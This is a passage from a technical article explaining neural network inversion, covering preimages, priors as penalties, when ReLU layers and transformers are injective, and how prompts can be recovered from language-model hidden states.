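# Recovering Inputs from Deep Networks: Many-to-One Mappings and the Priors That Make Inversion Possible

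## What it means to invert a network

Network inversion is the task of finding an input that makes a trained neural network produce a given output. An image classifier, for example, takes a photograph and returns a score for each kind of object it can label. Inverting it means starting from those scores, or from numbers the network computes on the way to them, and looking for a photograph that would produce them. Usually a great many photographs would. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and a classifier with 1,000 classes reduces them to 1,000 scores, so the scores alone do not determine the picture. Recovering one recognisable image therefore requires a prior, which is an assumption about which inputs are likely before looking at the network's output. The main difficulty in interpreting an inverted image is telling what came from the network's numbers and what came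 from the prior.

### Running a network backwards

A deep network is a chain of functions, its layers. In the simplest kind, each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to every number in the result:

h₁ = φ(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁ + b₂), and so on.

A common choice of φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The numbers a layer produces for an input x are called the features, code or representation of x at that layer, usually written Φ(x). A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into positive probabilities that add up to one.

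Training changes the weights. The software measures the error on some examples, works out by the chain rule how the error depends on each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. The shifting is gradient descent; the layer-by-layer calculation of the derivatives is backpropagation. Inversion applies the same calculation to the input, so the weights stay fixed and the pixels move. One step of the search, essentially as Weber (2021), in *Exploiting the Hidden Tasks of GANs*, writes it, is

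x ← x − η ∇ₓ δ(f(x), y*),

where f is the network, y* the desired output, δ any measure of disagreement between the two, and η a small step size. The search begins from a guess, which may be random noise, a blank image or a real photograph, and repeats the step until the disagreement is negligible.

### What the search tries to match

The least demanding target is a single class score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, searched for the image I that maximises S(I) − λ‖I‖², where S is the logit of one class, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ is the weight on that sum. They preferred the logit to the softmax probability because a search can raise the probability of "dog" by lowering the scores of all the other classes. Without the subtracted term, the search may have no maximum, because in many networks a logit can grow without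 limit as the pixel values grow. The search has no original image to recover, so Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, treat it as "activation maximization" and keep the word "inversion" for recovering an image from its code.

A stricter target is the full output vector, with a prescribed value for every class, but even matching this closely does not ensure a recognizable input. *Inverting Neural Networks* (Pattichis, Janampa and colleagues, 2026) tests such targets on classifiers of handwritten digits. One classifier, a fine-tuned version of the large pretrained image network DINOv3, labelled 99.8% of its validation digits correctly. Even so, the search found images that look like random static but receive a probability of at least 0.9 for the chosen digit and at most 0.1 for each of the others. The images found for a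 single-layer network still somewhat resembled digits, but this resemblance disappeared with two or more layers.

The target may instead be the features of an intermediate layer. Running a real image x₀ through part of the network gives the features Φ₀ = Φ(x₀), and the search looks for an x with Φ(x) close to Φ₀. An early layer may have hundreds of thousands of numbers to match, while a late one may have perhaps a thousand. At the last layer the features are the logits, so matching them is the same as matching the full output. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) shows five different reconstructions of one photograph from a code of 1,000 numbers taken from that end of a classifier, all practically equivalent to the model.

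### Preimages and ill-posed problems

The set of all inputs that a network f maps to a given output y* is the preimage of y*:

{x : f(x) = y*}.

A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same output, so every preimage contains at most one input. A continuous function from a region of d-dimensional space into a space of fewer than d dimensions cannot be injective. Weber points out that equal dimensions do not guarantee injectivity either. Some information loss is desirable, since a classifier that returns "dog" in both sunlight and shade has to discard the lighting somewhere in the network. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves the features unchanged, and the preimage of an output describes all the invariances at that output.

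In 1902 the mathematician Jacques Hadamard set out three conditions for a problem to be well-posed: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. A problem that fails any of these conditions is ill-posed, and network inversion can fail all three.

- **Existence.** A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so a target that asks for a feature of −1 after a ReLU has an empty preimage. Noise added to stored features can create such a target.
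- **Uniqueness.** This fails whenever the preimage holds more than one input, which for a classifier's output is the normal case.
- **Stability.** Suppose a network has two inputs and two outputs, x₁ + x₂ and 0.001(x₁ − x₂). The map is injective, yet an error of 0.001 in the second output shifts the recovered difference x₁ − x₂ by a whole unit.

The inverse in the last example is continuous, so mathematicians call the problem ill-conditioned rather than ill-posed, but the practical harm is the same. *A Unified Framework for Lifted Training and Inversion Approaches* (Wang, Valavanis and colleagues, 2025) treats network inversion as one inverse problem among many, and describes instability as the most pervasive difficulty across such problems. Non-uniqueness is probably the larger difficulty when working backwards from the last layers of a classifier, because even noise-free features do not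 determine the input.

Gradient descent returns one member of the preimage, or something close to one, and gives no information about the rest. Weber describes a typical outcome for images, in which a search from a random start soon reaches an input that barely differs from the starting noise but satisfies f(x) = y* almost exactly. Such inputs are closely related to adversarial examples, which are inputs with imperceptible changes that alter a classifier's answer.

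### How a prior becomes a penalty

Bayes' rule shows how to choose among the members of a preimage. Let p(x) be the prior, the probability of an input before anyone has looked at the features. After the features Φ₀ are known, the probability of x is the posterior,

p(x | Φ₀) ∝ p(Φ₀ | x) · p(x).

Taking logarithms and reversing the sign turns the product into a sum:

−log p(x | Φ₀) = −log p(Φ₀ | x) − log p(x) + constant.

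The most probable input is the one that makes the right-hand side smallest. Now suppose that the recorded features equal Φ(x) plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². The first term is then ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / 2σ², apart from a constant, and the task is to minimise

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / 2σ² + R(x), where R(x) = −log p(x).

The first part is a mismatch term. The second, R, is the regulariser: a penalty that is large for inputs the prior makes unlikely. If the prior is itself Gaussian, centred on zero with variance τ² for each pixel, then R(x) = ‖x‖² / 2τ² plus a constant, and multiplying everything by 2σ² gives

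‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² + λ‖x‖², with λ = σ²/τ².

The weight λ is therefore the ratio of the noise in the features to the spread of the prior. In many inversions the features contain no noise, and σ² is then a tolerance that the person running the search picks, usually by trying several values.

Conversely, adding a penalty R for practical reasons amounts to using a prior proportional to exp(−R(x)), and that prior may be implausible. The squared norm, for example, corresponds to pixels that vary independently around a mean, so a typical sample looks like television static. This prior makes extreme pixel values unlikely but does little else to separate photographs from noise.

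### An example with two numbers

Take a "network" that adds its two inputs, y = x₁ + x₂, and suppose the observed output is 2. The preimage is a straight line through (1, 1), (2, 0), (−5, 7) and infinitely many other points. Adding the squared-norm penalty, the search minimises

(x₁ + x₂ − 2)² + λ(x₁² + x₂²).

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + λx₁ = 0 and (x₁ + x₂ − 2) + λx₂ = 0. Subtracting one from the other shows that x₁ = x₂, and substituting back gives

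x₁ = x₂ = 2/(2 + λ).

For λ = 0.1 both inputs come out at about 0.95, and as λ shrinks towards zero the answer approaches (1, 1). Centring the penalty on (2, 0) instead changes it to λ((x₁ − 2)² + x₂²). Both the mismatch and the penalty are then zero at (2, 0), so that point is the answer for every positive λ. The observation was the same in both cases, so the change of prior alone moved the answer from near (1, 1) to (2, 0).

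In the full posterior, the contributions of the observation and the prior separate exactly. Under the Gaussian prior, the sum and the difference of the two inputs are independent, and the observation constrains only the sum, so the spread of x₁ − x₂ is unchanged. Anything a reconstruction implies about the difference therefore comes from the prior, however closely the reconstruction fits the observation.

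Even without the penalty, the starting guess acts as a prior because it determines which solution the search reaches. Each step of plain gradient descent on (x₁ + x₂ − 2)² changes x₁ and x₂ by the same amount, so their difference stays constant. A search from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and one from (3, 0) ends at (2.5, −0.5). Each endpoint is the point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 nearest the start.

A penalty also moves the answer slightly off the preimage. With the squared norm, the recovered inputs add up to 4/(2 + λ), which is less than 2. Lu, Kita and Nishikawa (1999), in *Inverting Feedforward Neural Networks Using Linear and Nonlinear Programming*, objected to penalties for this reason. In their test on a network with six inputs, gradient descent with a penalty towards a chosen input failed to converge on the required output even when the penalty was small. They proposed choosing, from the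 inputs that match the output exactly, the one nearest a reference point. On the line above, with the origin as reference, that gives exactly (1, 1). Their objection is sound where exactness matters, but they report that their method needs more memory and time, and for images a small mismatch is generally acceptable.

### From spelling words to reconstructing photographs

The idea is about as old as backpropagation. Williams (1986), in *Inverting A Connectionist Network Mapping By Back-Propagation of Error*, observed that, given any two of a network's input, weights and output, one can solve for the third. He trained a small network to pronounce seven short words, such as "can", "war" and "won", then ran it backwards to spell words from their sounds. The right vowel was often ambiguous until the next consonant arrived. He also noted that the problem is generally underdetermined, so one must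 look for a solution near a given starting point or satisfy several requirements at once. Linden and Kindermann reached the same algorithm independently in 1989. *Inversion of feedforward neural networks* (Jensen, Reed and colleagues, 1999) surveyed a family of inversion methods with uses in sonar, control and power system security. In the same year, *Time series prediction via neural network inversion* introduced a regulariser to make inversion less ill-posed. According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, these earlier methods lacked a prior specific to natural images. Their 2014 paper supplied simple ones, and much of the later work replaces these with richer priors, some learned from data by other networks.

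People invert networks for different reasons. Interpretability researchers want to know what a layer retains and what it loses, so they treat anything the prior contributes as contamination. Privacy testers want to know what an outsider could learn. In split inference, a device runs the first layers of a network and sends the features to a server, which runs the rest. *What Your Features Reveal* (2025) presents an attack that reconstructs images from such features after training on only 4,096 pictures. A related threat, the model inversion attack, tries to recover the private data a model was trained on. An attacker may want a strong prior, but a tester has to check that a recovered detail came from the features, because a plausible face that came from the prior exposes nobody. Others invert networks to make training data. Pattichis and colleagues suggest retraining a classifier on the meaningless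 images it accepts, and using the inverse as an image generator when the results are good. Image generation doesn't require an original to recover, so the prior's contribution is useful there.

### Four measures of a reconstruction

Feature distance is the gap between the features of the reconstruction and the target features, often normalised as ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖², which is zero for an exact match. It is the only one of the four measures here that requires nothing beyond the network and the target. However, it does not depend on where the reconstruction lies within the preimage, so every point on the line x₁ + x₂ = 2 has a feature distance of zero.

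PSNR (peak signal-to-noise ratio) measures pixel accuracy in decibels as 10 log₁₀(M²/MSE), where M is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared difference from the original; higher is better. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) measures perceptual difference by passing both images through a pretrained classifier and adding up the weighted differences between their features at several layers; lower is better. LPIPS is therefore also a feature distance, though usually in a different network from the one being inverted. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced LPIPS and found that deep features agree with human judgements of similarity much better than PSNR does. Both measures require the original image. *FedPix* (2026) therefore uses them only in the researcher's evaluation of how much shared features leak, because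 the server in its setting never has the raw data.

FID (Fréchet inception distance), which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced, compares a whole set of images with a set of real ones. It takes features of both sets from a fixed classifier, summarises each set by its mean m and covariance matrix Σ, and computes

‖m₁ − m₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁^½ Σ₂ Σ₁^½)^½),

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries and lower is better. Because only means and covariances enter the formula, two sets with quite different features can receive the same score, as Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, explains. Nor does FID pair any reconstruction with its original, so a collection of sharp, realistic faces can score well even if every one of them is the wrong person.

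## Where layers lose information, and when an input can still be recovered

The operations between the input and the chosen layer determine how many inputs share the target features, and therefore how much information a prior must supply. Some operations map different inputs to identical outputs, while others map them to distinct outputs so close together that slight noise in the features makes the inputs indistinguishable.

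### Operations that merge inputs

A linear layer whose output has fewer dimensions than its input always maps some different inputs to the same output. Its weight matrix W has more columns than rows, so Wv = 0 for some nonzero vectors v, and x and x + v give the same output. The set of all vectors v with Wv = 0 is the null space of W. For the sum x₁ + x₂ in the earlier example, the null space consists of all multiples of (1, −1).

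A ReLU outputs 0 whenever its input, called the unit's pre-activation, is zero or negative, so pre-activations of −0.1 and −50 give the same output. A unit is active when its output is positive and inactive when its output is zero.

Max pooling replaces each small window of features with the largest value in it. The windows (3, 1, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 3, 2) both become 3, so the smaller values and the position of the largest are lost. A layer with a stride computes its output at only some positions, such as every second or fourth one. This need not lose information if the layer computes enough numbers at each of those positions, but in most classifiers the total number of values falls.

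The effect of normalisation depends on its type. Once training is over, batch normalisation subtracts a stored mean from each feature and divides by a stored standard deviation, which is easy to undo. Layer normalisation takes the mean and standard deviation from the current input's own features, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) come out the same. Multiplying all the features by a constant also changes almost nothing. (It would change nothing at all, except that implementations add a small constant to the variance before dividing.)

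Softmax loses very little information. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, but taking the logarithms of the probabilities recovers the logits up to that constant.

### Counting the free directions

AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, combines most of these operations. Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted a close copy of it, which alternates convolutions, ReLUs, max pooling and normalisation. (A convolution is a linear layer that applies the same small set of weights around every position.) The network takes a colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers. Its first convolution turns these into 290,400 features, more than the number of inputs. The first pooling layer then leaves 69,984, fewer than half the number of inputs, so the map cannot be injective from there on. The last layer returns 1,000 logits.

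ReLU and max pooling are piecewise linear. If one fixes which units are active and which entry is the largest in each pooling window, the network reduces to a single map x → Ax + b on the region of inputs that share this pattern. For the logits, A has 1,000 rows and 154,587 columns. Its rank is at most 1,000, so its null space has at least

154,587 − 1,000 = 153,587

dimensions. From an image inside such a region, one can move at least a short way in any of these directions without changing a single logit. They make up more than 99% of the dimensions of the input. An observer who sees only the softmax probabilities has one more free direction to deal with.

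This calculation leaves out AlexNet's normalisation layers, which are not linear. When they are included, the same count holds for the network's derivative at each image, but the sets of equivalent images are generally curved. The count is a minimum, because inactive units can reduce the rank of A further. It does not show how far one can move before the pattern of active units changes, or what the equivalent images look like.

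### The preimage of a ReLU layer

For a single ReLU layer one can describe the whole preimage exactly. Suppose that the observed output is y = ReLU(Ax + b) and that aᵢ is row i of A. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, split this into two sets of conditions:

aᵢ·x + bᵢ = yᵢ for every active unit,

aᵢ·x + bᵢ ≤ 0 for every inactive unit.

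Each active unit gives an equation for x, and together these equations confine x to a flat set, such as a point, a line or a plane. Each inactive unit gives only an inequality, which rules out every x on one side of a boundary.

With n inputs, the preimage takes one of three forms:

- It is a single point if the active rows have rank n, which requires at least n active units.
- It is a bounded set if the active rows leave some directions free, but moving far enough along any of them, forwards or backwards, eventually switches on an inactive unit.
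- It is unbounded if there is a free direction along which no inactive unit ever switches on.

For the preimage to be bounded, the inactive rows, restricted to the free directions, must surround the origin. Behrmann and colleagues call this condition omnidirectionality. It requires at least k + 1 inactive units if there are k free dimensions. The inequalities alone can also narrow the preimage to a single point, but only if enough boundaries meet exactly there, which Behrmann and colleagues consider very unlikely unless someone designs the layer that way.

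All of this can be seen in a small layer with two inputs, no bias, and weight rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), whose outputs are ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₁ − x₂).

| Output | Conditions on the input | Preimage |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 0) | x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | the point (1, 2) |
| (0, 2, 0) | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ = 2, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | the segment x₂ = 2, −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0 |
| (0, 2, 1) | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ = 2, x₁ + x₂ = −1 | the point (−3, 2) |
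| (0, 0, 0) | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | the point (0, 0) |

For the output (0, 2, 0), only the second unit is active, and its value does not depend on x₁. Increasing x₁ past 0 switches on the first unit, and decreasing it past −2 switches on the third, so the preimage is the segment x₂ = 2, −2 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0. Without the third row, x₁ could decrease without limit, and the preimage would be the ray x₂ = 2, x₁ ≤ 0. The output (0, 0, 0) is an example of the coincidence mentioned above, since all three boundaries pass through the origin. Giving the third unit a bias of −1 moves its boundary, and the preimage of (0, 0, 0) grows into a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (0, −1).

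Given the features (0, 2, 0), a search with a small squared-norm penalty would return a point close to (0, 2), the end of the segment nearest the origin. The features determine that x₂ is 2 and that x₁ lies between −2 and 0. The prior, here the norm penalty, makes the search choose an x₁ near 0.

The same description applies to layers of any size, although listing every corner of a preimage soon becomes impractical. Carlsson (2019), in *Geometry of Deep Convolutional Networks*, notes that the computation required for fully connected layers grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Finding one point of the preimage, or testing whether the preimage is bounded, takes much less computation because both are linear programs.

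A ReLU layer with as many outputs as inputs loses information in most regions of its input space. Vallin, Larsson and Larson (2023), in *The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers*, show that if the weight rows of d units are linearly independent, the units' boundaries divide the space into 2ᵈ full-dimensional sectors. The layer preserves all d dimensions only in the sector where every unit is active. That is one sector in eight with three inputs, and one in 1,024 with ten.

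Behrmann and colleagues tested how often each type of preimage occurs in a trained network. They trained a classifier on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and gave its first layer 3,500 units so that roughly 784 would be active for a typical image. For each test image, they counted the active units and classified the preimage. They took images with 784 or more active units to have a single-point preimage. Images with between 723 and 784 active units had either bounded or unbounded preimages, and those with fewer than 723 all had unbounded ones. The inequalities therefore made a difference only in a narrow range, and even there they added little, because wherever the preimage was bounded, the equations had already fixed the image so closely that the remaining changes were imperceptible. For a layer like this one, the number of active units is a good first indicator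 of whether the features determine the input.

Preimages can be unbounded because pixels are allowed to take any real value. Requiring pixels to lie between black and white makes every preimage bounded, and Behrmann and colleagues point out that one can add such conditions to the system. This requirement is already a prior, though a very safe one.

Once a layer maps two inputs to the same features, later layers cannot separate them, because those layers compute the same result for both. A later layer loses no further information as long as it gives different outputs for the different features that can reach it. For example, a second ReLU applied directly after the first merges nothing new, because its inputs are already non-negative.

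### How wide a layer must be

A ReLU layer that is injective on all possible inputs needs at least two outputs per input. To see why, take a layer without biases and an input x at which no pre-activation is exactly zero. Every unit that is active at x is inactive at −x, and vice versa. Recovering inputs near x takes n active units, and recovering inputs near −x takes n others, which makes 2n in total. Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2021), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, prove that 2n outputs are also sufficient if one designs the weights, and that every design of this size has the form

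W = [B; −DB],

where B is an invertible n × n matrix, D is a diagonal matrix with positive entries, and the semicolon stacks one block on top of the other. The simplest case outputs ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and subtracting the second from the first gives back x. The layer with three rows above has two inputs and so falls one output short.

A layer with random weights needs far more outputs to be injective. Suppose the entries of W are independent Gaussian numbers, as they often are before training, and there are again no biases. In a typical direction about half the units are active, so about 2n outputs would be enough. But injectivity depends on the direction with the fewest active units, and in a high-dimensional space some directions have far fewer than average.

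Mathematicians took several years to find the exact width. Puthawala and colleagues showed that for large n, a Gaussian layer is almost never injective with up to 3.3 outputs per input and almost always injective with 10.5 or more. Others later lowered the upper figure to 9.091, and a heuristic from geometry suggested a sharp threshold at about 8.34. In *Injectivity of ReLU networks*, Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues (2024) noticed that counting active units in the worst direction is the same as finding the lowest energy of the spherical perceptron, a model from the physics of disordered materials. They used that field's non-rigorous methods to predict a threshold near 6.698, and proved a bound that rules out 8.34. Xie (2026) then proved their formula for the threshold in *The Injectivity Threshold of a Gaussian ReLU Layer*. As the layer grows, the probability of injectivity tends to zero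 below the threshold and to one above it. The proof places the threshold between 4 and 7, and numerical evaluation of the formula gives about 6.698. The result concerns large layers, but *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) found the transition at about the same ratio in simulations with 2 to 30 inputs.

Ordinary image networks are narrow by these standards. AlexNet's first convolution has 1.88 outputs per input, below the minimum of 2, so with its ReLU it must map some different real-valued inputs to the same output even before any pooling. The MNIST layer of Behrmann and colleagues had about 4.5 outputs per input, which is more than enough for a layer designed to be injective but below the Gaussian threshold. Trained weights are neither designed for injectivity nor random, so we can't tell from either threshold whether a trained layer like this one is injective.

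These thresholds are also stricter than most inversions need, because they cover inputs of unlimited size. *Convex Geometry of ReLU-Layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (Haider, Ehler and Balazs, 2023) restricts the inputs to a ball of radius r. If every row has length 1 and every unit has a bias of at least r, no pre-activation in the ball is negative, so the ReLU changes nothing and the layer is injective there if its rows span the input space. Smaller biases are often enough. For example, a layer with three rows of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees, each with a bias of ½, is injective on the unit disc, although no layer with three units is injective on the whole plane. The biases and the range of the data therefore matter as much as the width when inverting a real network.

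### Unique but unstable inverses

These thresholds don't apply to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope, say 0.01, instead of replacing them with zero. It maps different inputs to different outputs, so a layer that uses it is injective whenever its weight matrix is. But recovering a negative pre-activation then requires dividing by 0.01, which turns an error of 0.001 in the feature into an error of 0.1 in the recovered value.

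Singular values measure this effect for a whole network. Near a given input, the network behaves like a matrix A, which has perpendicular input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a singular value σᵢ. A small change of size ε along vᵢ changes the features by σᵢε, so inverting the network means dividing that change in the features by σᵢ. If σᵢ is zero, the features contain no information about that direction. If σᵢ is small but not zero, they contain some information, but noise of size e in the features can become an error of size e/σᵢ in the recovered input.

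The squared-norm penalty from the previous section shows how the prior takes over in such directions. Minimising ‖Ax − y‖² + λ‖x‖² with noise-free features recovers the fraction

σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

of the input's true component along vᵢ. With λ = 0.01, this is 99% for a singular value of 1 and about 1% for a singular value of 0.01. The reconstruction therefore takes some directions almost entirely from the features and others almost entirely from the prior, even when A is injective.

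For an injective ReLU layer without biases, Puthawala and colleagues give a guarantee that covers all inputs at once. The distance between two outputs is at least C times the distance between the two inputs, where

C = (1/√(2m)) · min σ(Wₓ).

Here m is the number of outputs, Wₓ contains the rows active at x, σ is the smallest singular value, and the minimum is taken over all x. When C is tiny, two very different inputs can have nearly the same features.

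Behrmann and colleagues measured singular values in small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour images. The largest singular values grew with depth and the smallest shrank, so the inverse became less stable. At the sixth layer of the wider network, a strided convolution and its ReLU removed many directions. Losing the weakest directions made the inverse more stable in those that remained. Behrmann and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and loss of information.

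The clearest example of an exact but unstable inverse is i-RevNet, an image classifier that Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built to lose nothing before its final stage. Each block splits its input into two halves, u and v, and computes

u′ = v, v′ = u + F(v),

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions, normalisations and ReLUs. To undo the block, one reads off v = u′ and then calculates u = v′ − F(v). Nobody ever has to invert F, so F may merge as many inputs as it likes. Suppose F(v) = v², which is not injective. The pair (3, −2) becomes (−2, 7), and going back gives v = −2 and u = 7 − 4 = 3. In place of pooling and strides, i-RevNet rearranges each 2 by 2 block of positions into one position with four times as many channels (numbers per position), which shrinks the picture without discarding anything.

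On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the fully invertible version had an error rate of 26.7%, compared with 24.7% for a conventional network of similar size. A larger injective version matched the conventional network's error rate. A classifier can therefore do well without merging inputs in its intermediate layers. The final stage, which averages over positions and reduces the result to 1,000 logits, is still many-to-one.

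Recovering ImageNet photographs from the last features before that stage gave a relative error of only 3 × 10⁻⁶. But Jacobsen and colleagues found that, at a typical image, the largest 10,000 of about 150,000 singular values accounted for 97% of the total sum of squares, so changing the image in most directions barely changes the features. The recovery worked because the features were available at full precision and the exact formula for the inverse was known. Someone with rounded or noisy features would lose much of the detail in the weak directions and would have to fill it in from a prior.

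### Language models and finite sets of inputs

A decoder-only transformer, the design behind most chatbots, processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it computes a vector called a hidden state from that token and the ones before it, and it uses the last token's hidden state to predict the next token. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely have different last-token states. This seems at first to contradict the information loss described above, because the network contains layer normalisation and other operations that merge inputs.

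For example, let y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are whole numbers from 0 to 9. Two different inputs give the same y only if w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ = 0, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the differences in x₁ and x₂. For each possible pair of differences, the weights that satisfy this equation form a line in the (w₁, w₂) plane. These finitely many lines have no area, so weights drawn from a continuous distribution give every input a different y with probability one. If x₁ and x₂ could be any real numbers, every choice of weights would give some different inputs the same y.

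The proof for transformers follows the same plan:

1. For two different prompts, the squared distance between their last-token states is a real-analytic function of the network's weights, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near every point.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which is the general term for a set with no area or volume.
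3. There is at least one choice of weights that separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. If the prompts first differ at an early token, for example, one can set an attention head, the component that copies information between positions, to copy that token to the end.
4. There are finitely many pairs of prompts, so all the bad weights together still have measure zero, and random initialisation avoids them.
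5. A step of gradient descent cannot squeeze a set with positive volume into one without volume, so training for any finite number of steps avoids them too.

Each step depends on an assumption. The vocabulary and the maximum length must be finite, a condition that von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, calls crucial. The activation functions must be analytic, which is true of the smooth functions in most language models but not of ReLU. The weights must start from a continuous random distribution. The arithmetic must use real numbers, but computers round, and von Strauss notes that the theorem does not cover clipping or low-precision updates during training. A collision can also be created deliberately by giving two tokens the same embedding, the vector that represents a token at the input.

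The theorem puts no lower limit on how far apart two states are. In the small example, the weights 1 and 1.001 separate all pairs of digits, but (3, 5) gives 8.005 and (4, 4) gives 8.004, and rounding to one decimal place merges them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore tested for collisions by comparing the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, in models including GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1. They found none. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again found none. This is strong evidence that ordinary prompts don't collide, although the tests cover only a tiny fraction of all possible prompts.

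The measured distances between states also give a safe limit for rounding. According to von Strauss, if the smallest distance between any two states in a set is M and each state has d numbers, then rounding every number to a grid with spacing below M/√d cannot cause a collision. Nikolaou and colleagues found a smallest distance of 0.620 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, where each state has 4,096 numbers, so the safe spacing is about 0.0097. In the first layer the smallest distance was 0.001, so the safe spacing is several hundred times finer.

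In von Strauss's tests on Llama and Qwen models, rounding the hidden states to 8 bits caused no collisions, but rounding them to 4 bits caused a few. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even with 4-bit weights, but this is a milder test because rounding the weights changes the function while still letting its outputs take finely spaced values.

Even when only one prompt could have produced a set of hidden states, finding it requires a search method. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, uses the hidden states at every position of a chosen layer. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. For a prompt of 20 tokens and GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this takes at most about a million trials. Searching for the whole prompt from the last state alone would involve roughly 10⁹⁴ possibilities, and Nikolaou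 and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, SIPIT recovered every token from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. A tenth of these prompts were random token sequences, so the recovery did not rely on a prior about plausible language.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a search closer to image inversion, also on GPT-2 Small. For each position, they adjusted a continuous vector by gradient descent until it reproduced the hidden state, then tested the nearest real tokens. They recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly with up to 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with a longer search and up to 10,000 candidates. Most failures involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose embeddings lie close together. Names, numbers and technical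 terms were easier to recover, which raises privacy concerns. On a comparison set of 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was about 47 times faster than the more accurate version of their method.

When they fed the recovered tokens back through the model, the mismatch with the target states was about ten orders of magnitude smaller for correct prompts than for incorrect ones. Feature distance is therefore a reliable way to check recovered text, but it cannot distinguish between the many images that produce the same output from an image classifier.

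Restricting inputs to tokens makes recovery possible. If GPT-2 Small could take arbitrary vectors instead of token embeddings, an input of 20 vectors would have 20 × 768 = 15,360 free numbers. The last state has only 768 numbers, so at least 14,592 directions would remain undetermined. The vocabulary therefore acts as an extremely strong prior, and the prior is correct because every real prompt consists of tokens.

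Digital images are also a finite set, because each colour value is usually one of 256 levels. AlexNet has about 10 to the power 372,000 possible inputs, but its 1,000 logits, stored as 32-bit numbers, can take at most about 10 to the power 9,600 different combinations of values. Many images must therefore share the same logits, whatever the weights are. GPT-2 Small has about 10 to the power 4,800 possible prompts of the maximum length, 1,024 tokens. At 32 bits, its last-token state can take at most about 10 to the power 7,400 values, which is enough for each of these prompts to have a different state. At 16 bits, it can take only about 10 to the power 3,700, so some of the longest prompts must share a state, though shorter ones need not.

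## What the equivalent inputs look like

The preimage of a classifier's output for one photograph contains the photograph and, if training went well, something close to its ordinary variations, such as the same dog slightly further left or in dimmer light. It also contains inputs that any person would label differently, such as a truck or static. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, separate the two kinds using an outside judge, usually a person. A change of input is a nuisance change if the judge's label stays the same, and a semantic change if the label differs. A designer wants a classifier to be invariant to nuisance changes but not to semantic ones, a fault that can easily fail to show up in test accuracy.

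In a toy problem, points lie on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and a classifier has to tell which. One possible classifier computes a point's length from the first 99 coordinates only and answers "outer" if the result is above 5.5. It would misclassify a point on the outer sphere only if the last coordinate exceeded about 8.35, which practically never happens for a randomly chosen point, so its test accuracy is perfect. But changing the last coordinate of the inner point (1, 0, …, 0) from 0 to 9.95 moves it to the outer sphere without changing the classifier's output. When Jacobsen and colleagues trained a real network on these spheres, it classified every held-out point correctly, yet they could still move any inner point to the outer sphere without changing the network's prediction.

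### Swapping the logits of two images

For photographs, nobody can write down the preimage this way, and a search returns only one member of it. Jacobsen and colleagues got round the problem by building a classifier whose preimages they could compute exactly. The i-RevNet of the previous section loses information only at its final stage, which reduces the features to logits. Their new network, the fully invertible RevNet, has no such stage. It turns an image of d numbers into d other numbers, z = F(x), and F has an exact inverse. For C classes, C of these numbers serve directly as the logits, z_s. The other d − C are leftover variables, z_n, which play no part in the classification. The preimage of a set of logits is then

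{F⁻¹(z_s, z_n) : z_n takes any value}.

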